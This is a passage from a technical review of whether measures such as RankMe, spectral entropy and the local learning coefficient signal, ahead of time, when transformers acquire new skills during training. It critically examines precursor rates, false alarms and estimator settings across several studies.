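Some researchers use the squares of the singular values, which gives the large directions more weight. Singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give a RankMe of 3.5, while their squares give 2.3. Others report the normalised spectral entropy, which is the entropy itself divided by the logarithm of the number of available dimensions, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The numbers in different studies are therefore not comparable, though a steep fall should show up in all of them.

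### Eight tasks in six small transformers

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) directly tested whether the effective dimension changes before a model learns a skill. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. A combination counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got at least half of the test examples right, provided its accuracy stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. The models learned 142 of the 144 combinations, at steps ranging from 100 to 56,000.

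Billa also computed RankMe for each task separately, from the last layer's representations of 200 examples of that task. Within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task in every model, then recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 at all six model sizes, while the minimum for multiplication was higher in larger models. The fall was deepest near the output. In the second-smallest model, for example, RankMe for modular arithmetic fell to 1.7 in the last layer and to 8.2 in the first.

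Accuracy on what Billa calls the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) mostly rose later. Billa counts a measure as a precursor if its characteristic change comes before the model learns the task. For RankMe, that change is its minimum. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe was a precursor for all three hard tasks at all six sizes and in all three random seeds, a total of 54 cases.

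### An early event precedes every late one

The 100% rate is less impressive given how late the models learned the hard tasks. At the middle level, no model learned one before step 2,600, long after the collapse. Any event in the first 1,000 steps would therefore have had a precursor rate of 100%, including the end of the learning-rate warm-up at step 1,000. The result is even less surprising because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them. Two other measures, the largest curvature of the loss and the rank of the gradient covariance, also had precursor rates of 100% on the hard tasks in the smallest model, but both fluctuated so much between checkpoints that Billa considers them unreliable.

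The rate drops when models learn hard tasks early. An appendix gives a rate of 89% for two of the larger models, which would be eight of the nine combinations of hard task and level. The exception is probably single-digit multiplication, which those models had learned by steps 900 and 500.

It drops much further if one dates learning differently. Billa also recorded the log-probability of the correct answer, a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, and noted when it was halfway from its initial to its final value. The table shows how often the minimum of RankMe came first on hard tasks.

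| Model size (parameters) | Before half of the answers were correct | Before log-probability was halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 89% |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 33% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 33% |
| 85 million | 89% | 22% |

Billa prefers accuracy to log-probability because the models still got at most 15% of answers right when log-probability was halfway through its improvement, so they could not yet do the task. That is a reasonable way to define a capability. But in the larger models, log-probability had usually reached that halfway point by the time RankMe hit its minimum, so the collapse did not come before the learning itself.

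A precursor rate also does not measure false alarms, because it counts only skills that the models learned. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers in the main experiment, so this case could be used to check for a false alarm. Billa left it out of the precursor rate and gave no separate dimension curve for it, but reports that the dimension collapsed on all eight tasks at all six model sizes, over the same range of steps and in nearly the same way. The dimension therefore probably collapsed for this skill too. However, the model may have been close to learning the skill. A model of the same size learned it at step 84,000 in another run, in which Billa froze the output-side layer for the first 1,000 steps.

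### Logical deduction in Pythia

The Pythia language models provide a clearer negative case. On seven sets of test inputs, including grammar, analogies, factual recall and ordinary text, Billa found the same early collapse, by 50–90%, followed by a partial recovery. None of the seven showed a gap between the collapse and the skill, and Billa attributes this to the sets being easy for these models. Billa then screened seven more benchmarks for one that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned late, and found a logical deduction task about putting objects in order. Accuracy was zero through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training.

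RankMe on the logical deduction prompts fell to 7.8 at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that this preceded the skill by roughly 49,000 steps. That appears to be the gap between step 1,000 and step 50,000, when the model still got three quarters of the answers wrong. Under the 50% criterion used for the small transformers, the gap would be 142,000 steps. With either figure, no one could have predicted from the fall at step 32 when the skill would appear.

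The 410-million-parameter model went through almost the same collapse on the same prompts. Its RankMe fell to 6.8 at step 32 and also recovered by step 1,000. But its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, so it never learned the task by Billa's criterion. An alarm triggered by the collapse would have gone off for both models and been false for this one.

Billa sees the similarity across sizes as an advantage, because researchers could then use a cheap small model to learn what to expect in an expensive large one. RankMe ordered the seven input sets nearly the same way in the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. However, if the curves look alike in a model that will acquire a skill and in one that won't, they contain little information about that skill, which limits their use as a warning signal.

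### Reading the answer from the representations

A collapse in dimension could still mean that the network is organising itself around a task. Billa used linear probes to check whether the representations contained the answers before the models could give them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained separately, here to predict the correct output token from the last layer's representation. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned two-digit addition, the model got 43% of the sums right, while the probe got 75% of the tokens right. Billa found that probe accuracy was higher than model accuracy for all eight tasks.

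The metric objection applies here, because the model had to get every digit of an answer right, while the probe was scored on single digits. At 75% per digit, the probe would get 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers right, which is about as well as the model did. This difference in scoring can't explain every gap, though. On copying five tokens, the smallest model got no answers right, while the probe got 81% of tokens right, which would give about 35% of whole answers.

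The probe's score can also reflect what the probe itself has learned. On comparing numbers, the probe scored well even with random model weights, because it could learn the comparison directly from the inputs. Training it requires the correct answers, so it can only test for a skill that someone has already named. Measuring dimension requires less prior knowledge of the skill, but each of Billa's curves still came from examples of one task.

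### Phases of pretraining on general text

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured RankMe on ordinary web text, which avoided having to choose a task. The measurements used the last layer's representation of the last token in each text, for models from Pythia and OLMo, another family of open language models. In both families, the effective dimension collapsed while the learning rate was warming up, then expanded by a factor of two to three, and finally contracted as the variation concentrated along the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

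The early collapse coincided with repetitive outputs that ignored the context, so representations may crowd together early in training mainly because the model still produces much the same output for every input. This could also explain the low minimum in Billa's experiments. Billa attributes the value of 2 for modular arithmetic to the two-dimensional circle on which the remainders can be arranged. But the minimum came thousands of steps before most of the models could do the task, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used ten dimensions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies.

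The two later phases coincided with broad changes in behaviour. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions came to resemble those of a model that looks up the longest matching passage in the training data and counts what followed it, and the resemblance peaked late in the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases. Li and colleagues showed that these changes occur together, but not that the dimension changes first. Because a run has only two or three broad phases, almost every skill must appear during one of them. The number of phases is also not fixed, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed signs of another expansion and contraction later in training.

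Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, combined a dimension measure with the curvature of the loss and with linguistic probes. They trained transformers on artificial sentences in which they knew every word's part of speech and role, such as agent or patient. Their dimension estimate uses the distance from each representation to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$:

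$$\text{ID} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In a high-dimensional cloud of points, a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be about equally far away. If the second is consistently 10% farther than the first, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 10, and if it is twice as far, about 1.4. Unlike RankMe, this measure follows curved shapes. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, whereas RankMe counts the two directions that the circle occupies.

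Aljaafari and colleagues found that the dimension stabilised as the curvature collapsed, and that the models became more accurate on parts of speech and semantic roles at about the same time. A signal that changes together with the skill can at best detect a transition as it happens. The two geometric measures in TRACE are task-agnostic, but the framework as a whole is not, because its linguistic part relies on annotated text.

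### Spectral entropy before grokking

The best evidence that dimension can fall shortly before a transition comes from grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and computed the normalised spectral entropy every 200 steps on 512 training examples. As the network went from memorising to generalising, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61. With 128 dimensions available, this is a drop from about 44 effective directions to 19.

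Truong and colleagues dated the collapse to the first measurement at which the entropy had fallen by more than 0.05 over the last five measurements. The collapse came before generalisation in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps, and the runs took an average of 14,360 steps to generalise. The rule uses only past data, so researchers could apply it during training. Unlike the sparsity measure in Nanda and colleagues' work, the entropy can be calculated without knowing the right basis. In five further runs, the entropy fell as the representations lined up with the sine and cosine waves of the addition circuit, with an average correlation of −0.82, even though the entropy formula contains no waves.

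Truong and colleagues also tested whether the collapse matters for generalisation. During training, they blended each example's representation with 10% of another example's, which prevented the usual collapse in entropy. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps on average, and by about 8,300 when they also kept the size of the weights changing as it normally would. The collapse therefore seems to be part of how this network generalises, but they acknowledge that the blending may also have slowed learning in other ways.

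Their second alarm, a fixed entropy threshold of 0.609, is less convincing. The threshold is the average entropy at the step when the networks generalised, so nobody could have set it before the first runs had finished. It also came too late in three of the five further runs, where the networks generalised while the entropy was still above the threshold, at 0.617, 0.654 and 0.621. The other two generalised at 0.607 and 0.555.

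Truong and colleagues then forecast the remaining time from the distance to the threshold:

$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.709, the forecast would be about 5,500 steps until generalisation. The 95% interval is roughly ±6,000 steps, so generalisation could be imminent or 11,000 steps away. The reported average error of 3–4% applies one step before the network generalised, when an error of 3.2% still amounts to some 460 steps. The reported lead time of about 12,000 steps has a similar weakness, because it starts when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true date, and that moment can be identified only afterwards. However, the distance to the threshold predicted the remaining time better than the size of the weights or the training accuracy did.

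The collapse was a less reliable sign on other problems. When the same kind of network learned to combine permutations of five objects, all ten runs generalised, but the rule detected a collapse beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short training time, since the rule needs 1,000 steps of data. In a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but the network still had not generalised after 80,000 steps. The structure that representations concentrate on when their dimension falls may not be the one that solves the task.

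### A threshold that every run crosses

In *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026), the aim is a threshold that follows from theory, so that nobody has to calibrate it on finished runs. Yang fits a set of round clusters to the representations without letting the fit affect the network's training. All the cluster centres start at the same point, the mean of the data. Whether they stay there depends on how wide the clusters are compared with the spread of the data. Let $\beta$ be the inverse of a cluster's variance, $K$ the number of clusters and $\lambda_{\max}$ the variance of the representations along their widest direction. The stability of the merged centres depends on the quantity

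$$\frac{\beta}{K}\,(1-\beta\,\lambda_{\max}).$$

Small separations between the cluster centres shrink while $\beta$ is below the critical value $\beta_c = 1/\lambda_{\max}$ and grow once $\beta$ exceeds it. Here $\beta$ is the inverse of each cluster's variance, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the representations along their widest direction. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is 4, for example, the centres separate once the variance of each cluster drops below 4. Yang tracks the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ during training as an indicator of when the representations first allow a division into clusters. The ratio can be computed without labels, but it compares the widest direction with the cluster width and doesn't count directions.

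In 15 grokking runs, the ratio crossed 1 between steps 34 and 60, thousands of steps before most of the networks generalised. Yang interprets the crossing as the point when generalisation becomes possible, and argues that the visible change can come orders of magnitude later. When Yang varied the weight decay, the average time to generalise ranged from 8,900 steps at the strongest setting to 147,167 at the weakest, but the timing of the crossing barely changed.

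The three runs without weight decay crossed at the same time as the others but had not generalised when Yang stopped them at 50,000 steps. Their ratio ended higher than the average for any setting that did generalise. Networks with weak weight decay needed more than 50,000 steps, so these three runs alone don't prove that networks without weight decay would never generalise. Even if they would, the crossing occurs at the same early step in every run, so it can't distinguish runs that generalise in 9,000 steps from runs that take 147,000. Yang proposes combining the ratio with the weight decay to forecast when a network will generalise, but the forecast then depends only on the weight decay, through a power law fitted to completed runs on the same task.

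Language models present a more basic obstacle. In a middle layer of the smallest Pythia model Yang examined, the variance along the widest direction is about 380 times the average, so the ratio is already past its critical value when the fit begins. Yang saw a full crossing only while training a separate network to break down a fully trained Pythia model's activations into simpler features. That crossing occurred in the second network's training, so it can't be used to forecast new skills in the language model.

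### Something, when or what

A change in effective dimension can show that a network is reorganising, but a narrow skill may barely change the dimension measured on general text. Suppose the representations occupy 100 effective directions, and a new skill adds one that carries 0.1% of the total weight in the formula. RankMe rises only to about 100.3. Small transitions are hard to see in the average loss for the same reason. Yet directions with little variance, which have little influence on RankMe, can hold most of the information a model needs for a test. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the representations of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on SciQ stayed at about 85%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%.

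Geometric measures are also imprecise about timing. Billa tested whether the minimum value of RankMe predicts the order in which tasks are learned. It separated easy tasks from hard ones, but did no better than chance among tasks of similar difficulty. Whether a geometric signal changes before or after the loss can also depend on how the signal is processed. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) compares the validation loss with a ratio of two singular values, computed over a moving window of the training trajectory. The loss changed one step before the ratio with a window of 10, but one step after it with a window of 20.

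A change in effective dimension doesn't show which skill a model is acquiring, whether the dimension rises or falls. In grokking, the spectral entropy falls before the network generalises, while Aljaafari and colleagues expected the dimension to rise during the shift to abstract categories and then stabilise. Yang found a similar ambiguity when training image models with deliberately altered procedures. In two of the altered runs, the cluster ratio departed from that of a normal run by epoch 2, eight epochs before accuracy diverged. One of these models finished at about 25% accuracy and the other at 70%, compared with 55% for the normal run. The eight-epoch lead is tentative because there was only one run per condition and Yang chose the detection thresholds afterwards. Even a reliable version of this signal would not have shown whether the model was getting better or worse.

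Computing the dimension separately on many narrow probe sets would make a small change easier to see and indicate which kind of input it affects. But someone would still have to choose the probe sets before the skill appeared.

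## Changes in the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much a network's parameters can vary around a checkpoint without raising the loss, whereas effective dimension describes the vectors inside the network. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Its definition doesn't refer to any particular skill, so it is a natural candidate for detecting transitions that no one has specified in advance.

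### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose the parameters $w^*$ lie at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases, where the logarithm drops out. A lower $\lambda$ means the region shrinks more slowly, so the valley is more degenerate.

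With a single parameter $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region where the loss is at most $\epsilon$ runs from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. If $\epsilon$ falls by a factor of 10,000, the first region shrinks 100-fold and the second only tenfold.

The LLC depends on the shape of the loss at the bottom of a valley and the number of parameters that affect the loss, not on how steep the valley is. A loss of $100w^2$ makes the region ten times narrower than $w^2$ does, but the factor is the same at every $\epsilon$, so the exponent is still 1/2. If each parameter has its own term in the loss, their contributions add up, and a parameter with no effect contributes nothing. Parameters can also be jointly redundant. With a loss of $(u+v)^2$, one can raise $u$ and lower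 $v$ by the same amount without changing the loss, so the two parameters together have an LLC of only 1/2. A model with $d$ parameters and no degeneracy has an LLC of $d/2$, and neural networks have much lower values.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The standard estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced, samples parameter settings around the checkpoint and records how much higher their loss is on average. It draws them from the distribution

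$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

and then computes

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The product $n\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and $\gamma$ how strongly it pulls the samples back to the checkpoint. Without the pull, the mean loss for one parameter is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

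Researchers draw the samples using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise.

The pull affects which directions the estimate counts. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a quadratic valley. In the notation above, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

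$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets $n\beta$ to about 21.7 for its main language model. It describes a $\gamma$ of 100, although its summary of the settings lists 200. With a $\gamma$ of 100, a direction with curvature 100 contributes 0.48 to the estimate, close to the full 1/2, while one with curvature 1 contributes only 0.09. In practice the estimate is therefore a soft count of the stiffer directions, and the settings determine how much curvature a direction needs to count as stiff.

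Choosing the settings takes trial and error. The estimate diverges if the steps are too large, and doesn't settle before sampling ends if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the sampler moves to a better solution nearby. Hoogland and colleagues searched for good settings at the final checkpoint and then checked them at some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same kind of sampler for a related measurement. It reports trying values until one setting gave stable sampling at every selected checkpoint, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. Both procedures use checkpoints from late in training to decide how to measure early ones. For a forecast, a researcher would have to fix the settings in advance, perhaps on an earlier run.

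A further difficulty is that the theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, whereas a network in the middle of training is usually on a slope. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a perfectly straight slope with gradient $g$. The sampler drifts downhill, finds lower losses than at the checkpoint, and the estimate becomes

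$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

With the settings above and a gradient of length 1, this is −4.7, although no true LLC can be negative. A change in slope can therefore move the curve even if the degeneracy stays the same. A stronger pull reduces this error but also leaves more of the gentle directions out of the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, and they regard the theoretical explanation as an open problem.

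### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained noisy input-output pairs from a new linear rule, and the model had to infer the rule well enough to predict the next output.

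They divided each run into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. To find these points, they smoothed the curve, computed its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or had a local minimum close to zero. This rule doesn't refer to any particular skill, but the boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the tolerance for "close to zero". After setting the boundaries, they looked for changes in each model that matched the stages.

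| Model | Training steps | What changed during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions came to match how often one token follows another |
| Language | 900–6,500 | The model learned common phrases and began to use token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
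| Regression | 0–1,000 | The model learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights fell to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

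Only two of the eight boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, at steps 1,000 and 40,000 of the regression run. The LLC curve also showed more than simpler curvature measures did. In the regression model, the largest curvature and the sum of the curvatures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

The table's match between stages and skills is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hoogland and colleagues already knew the boundaries when they searched for changes to explain them. A network changes in so many ways that a determined search could probably find something in any interval. But they didn't invent the measures of induction for this purpose, and those measures did change in the third and fourth stages. The first four language-model stages also appeared in all five training runs that differed only in their random seed, though the last stage split further in three of them.

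The LLC did not clearly give early warning of in-context learning here. Its curve turned downwards at step 6,500, 2,000 steps before the start of the stage in which induction heads formed, but the previous-token heads, which are the first half of the mechanism, were already forming during those 2,000 steps. A turn is also recognisable only once the curve has fallen for a while, and Hoogland and colleagues located this one by smoothing a completed curve. A falling LLC also doesn't indicate a particular kind of change. It fell in the regression model's third and fourth stages too, when that model was becoming less robust, and Hoogland and colleagues could not explain the fall in the language model.

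Induction had an earlier sign, but recognizing it required knowledge of the mechanism. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read each other's output, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions changed measurably. Hoogland and colleagues found this with a score for pairs of heads, which they could interpret because they knew which heads ended up in the circuit.

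### Single heads and chosen data

Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the development of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. A narrower measurement might reveal smaller changes. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different set of texts.

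In two-layer models like the one above, the weight-refined curves of the heads were similar at first, then diverged into a distinctive pattern for each type of head. By the end of training, heads that followed simple algorithms, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values than heads that had memorised particular token sequences.

A researcher can compute the weight-refined LLC for every head without having a skill in mind. The data-refined version requires choosing texts, which raises the same problem as choosing a probe set.

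Ji and colleagues tested how well loss geometry reflects what components do in Pythia-1B. They first used interventions, without any geometry, to identify 26 attention heads and feed-forward layers that help the model close brackets correctly. Then they measured the loss geometry of all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, a component's estimated LLC had a rank correlation of 0.64 with how much removing it changed the model's predictions. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

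The results over time are more relevant to monitoring. Ji and colleagues compared changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. When a component's total curvature rose, its effect on the predictions tended to rise too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across all components. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend that the whole model shared.

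Another of their measures counts stiff directions, which is closer to the idea of an LLC. This count was more specific to each component, but across the 26 components in the bracket circuit, changes in it had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the components' effect. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important along directions that the data already constrained, so curvature increased but the number of stiff directions did not. A refined LLC could likewise miss a growing skill if the skill strengthens existing structure. Ji and colleagues also compared changes over the same interval, so even a high correlation would not have shown that geometry changes first.

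### Why one solution gives way to another

The reason to expect stages in the LLC at all comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow one set of parameters through training. It spreads probability over all possible settings and updates it as data arrive. A region of parameter space around one kind of solution is called a phase. After $n$ samples, the probability of a phase depends on its free energy,

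$$F = nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the bottom of the valley and $\lambda$ is its LLC. The phase with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

Each parameter setting gets a weight that shrinks exponentially with $n$ times its loss, so the best settings in a phase have a weight of about $e^{-nL}$. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the phase's minimum contribute little. The remaining settings have a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, by the definition of the LLC. Multiplying this weight by this volume and taking the negative logarithm gives $nL + \lambda\log n$, apart from smaller terms.

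The loss term grows faster than the logarithm, so more data can favour a more accurate solution even if it is less degenerate. Suppose phase A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and phase B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 60. At 10,000 samples, A has a free energy of about 5,092 and B about 5,453, so A dominates. They are equal when

$$0.01\,n = 50\log n,$$

which happens near $n = 54{,}500$. By 100,000 samples, B is ahead by more than 400.

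The switch is abrupt even though both formulas are smooth. The odds between the phases are the exponential of the difference in free energy, which changes by about 0.009 per sample near the crossing. The odds therefore go from 100:1 in favour of A to 100:1 in favour of B within roughly 1,000 samples, or 2% of the number needed to reach the crossing.

In this calculation, $n$ counts samples, not training steps, so Hoogland and colleagues present its application to a network trained by gradient descent as an analogy. They note some support from Chen and colleagues' work on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), where Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switched abruptly between solutions and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did. But the analogy does not explain everything in Hoogland and colleagues' results. In the standard example, a new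 phase has a lower loss and a higher LLC, whereas the LLC fell during three of the stages they observed. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they say a full theoretical account is still missing.

Grokking shows the limits of the analogy more clearly because the data set stays the same. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) decline to treat sample size as training time. They use the LLC to ask which of two solutions with nearly zero training loss is preferable, and treat the timing of the switch as a matter of training dynamics.

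### What a local measurement can't see

Even if the analogy were exact, measuring the present phase would not be enough for a forecast, because the crossing depends on the loss and LLC of both phases. In the example above, if B had an LLC of 30 instead of 60, it would take over near 19,800 samples rather than 54,500. If it had the same loss as A and a higher LLC, it would never take over. In all three cases, A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and both stay constant until any switch, so measurements of A alone could not show when a transition would happen or whether it would happen at all.

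Gradient descent provides more opportunity for a warning, because the network has to move from one solution to the other. Once it starts to move, the loss landscape around it changes, and the LLC could change before the network's behaviour does. Measuring the LLC would then detect a transition that had already begun inside the network but was not yet visible in its behaviour.

The sampler might also reach the next phase by itself if it is close enough. Researchers try to prevent this escape to a better solution when they tune the pull, because it spoils the estimate. But repeated escapes to the same place might help with forecasting. It is unclear how often a short random search would find such a place in a space with millions of dimensions, or whether training would go there too.

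### Does the LLC change first?

Billa found an early collapse in effective dimension in a study of eight arithmetic and sequence tasks, and also estimated the LLC in the smallest of the six models. Billa reports that the LLC peaked around step 400 and then declined continuously, with no distinct event before the model learned a task. A caption for the modular arithmetic results instead describes an LLC that rose together with accuracy, which would not be an early warning either.

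However, Billa judged the LLC and RankMe by different standards. The LLC peaked at step 400, before this model learned the hard tasks at the middle level of difficulty, between steps 5,700 and 6,900. Under the rule used for RankMe, that peak would also have counted as a perfect precursor, though with the same weakness as any other event that early.

Billa suggests that the LLC did worse because it combines tasks at different points in their development, while RankMe was computed for each task. But elsewhere Billa describes all the measures in the comparison as task-specific. If the LLC did combine tasks, its curve mixed the learning of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, so a separate step for each would have been surprising.

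Billa also cites Cullen and colleagues for the view that the LLC tracks transitions rather than predicting them, though their own description is slightly more favourable to prediction. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. After the networks had memorised the training examples, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on unseen examples increased sharply. Cullen and colleagues say the peak came before the transition to generalisation, but they did not build an alarm from it or measure a lead time. The curve they show is an average over seeds, and an alarm would have to work on single runs.

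The LLC's apparent lead also depends on the measure it is compared with. Its curve closely followed the validation loss, which can start to fall before accuracy jumps. When it does, the LLC may change earlier than accuracy but not earlier than a smooth measure of the same skill. The LLC could still be useful because, unlike validation loss, it doesn't require held-out examples of the task.

The theory in the same paper doesn't establish whether the LLC should rise or fall during grokking. For a network with 1,024 hidden units that adds modulo 53, as in the main experiment, the formulas give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a generic generalising one, although the generalising solution was expected to have the lower value. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and a generalising solution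 that uses fewer distinct units would have a lower LLC. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking therefore comes from the measured curves.

Researchers in developmental interpretability, which studies networks through how their structure forms, have been more optimistic in informal discussion. In their limited experience, the learning coefficient seems to reveal a transition in progress earlier than training and test performance do, for example in toy models that represent many features in few dimensions. They don't know whether this is early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form. This signal would be a nowcast, though possibly an early one, because the transition would already be under way.

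### Whether the settings explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement could come from the estimator. Billa used a pull of $\gamma = 10{,}000$, while Hoogland and colleagues describe a pull of 100. In a direction where the loss is flat, the samples spread around the checkpoint with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.01 for Billa and 0.1 for Hoogland and colleagues. Billa's sampler therefore explored a much smaller neighbourhood, though the two networks also have different architectures and their weights may differ in typical size.

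A very strong pull changes what the estimate measures. When $\gamma$ is much larger than $n\beta\mu$ in every direction, the formula for a quadratic valley reduces to

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\sum_i \mu_i,$$

which is the total curvature times a constant. An estimate in this range is no longer a count of stiff directions and can't register the degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from simpler measures. Whether Billa's estimates were in this range depends on the curvature of those networks. The estimates of Cullen and colleagues moved together with the total curvature until the end of grokking but then diverged from it, so theirs were not just a rescaled curvature.

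There may be no good sampler setting for a large model. Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When they made the pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull and the noise determined where the samples went, and the loss had almost no influence. They got around this by discarding samples outside a region where predictions stayed nearly the same, and by computing the curvature directly.

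Noise in the loss can also hide a turning point. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and used an estimator based on the variance of the sampled losses instead of their mean. Each loss came from a small batch, so some of the variance was due to the choice of batch. At epoch 40, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the variance. The uncorrected curve fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in all five runs. After Cai subtracted the noise, the curve in every run reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose. When Cai repeated the analysis with four strengths of the pull, the early drop and late rise appeared in 19 of 20 cases.

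This result applies only indirectly to the other studies, which used the mean. Batch noise always inflates a variance but largely averages out of a mean over many samples. The slope of the loss is a more likely source of error in the mean-based estimator, particularly early in training, when gradients are large. Billa's peak at step 400 falls in that period, before the learning rate had finished warming up, so it is hard to tell how much of the peak reflects degeneracy.

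The settings could therefore account for some of the difference, but so could the mixture of tasks, the choice of event and the measure of behaviour. To separate these explanations, someone would have to estimate the LLC on the same checkpoints with several strengths of the pull, and compare each curve with a smooth measure of the skill. The computation is manageable for small models. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one GPU to cover all the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter model, and far less time for later runs with fewer samples.

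## Correlated movement in the losses of different examples

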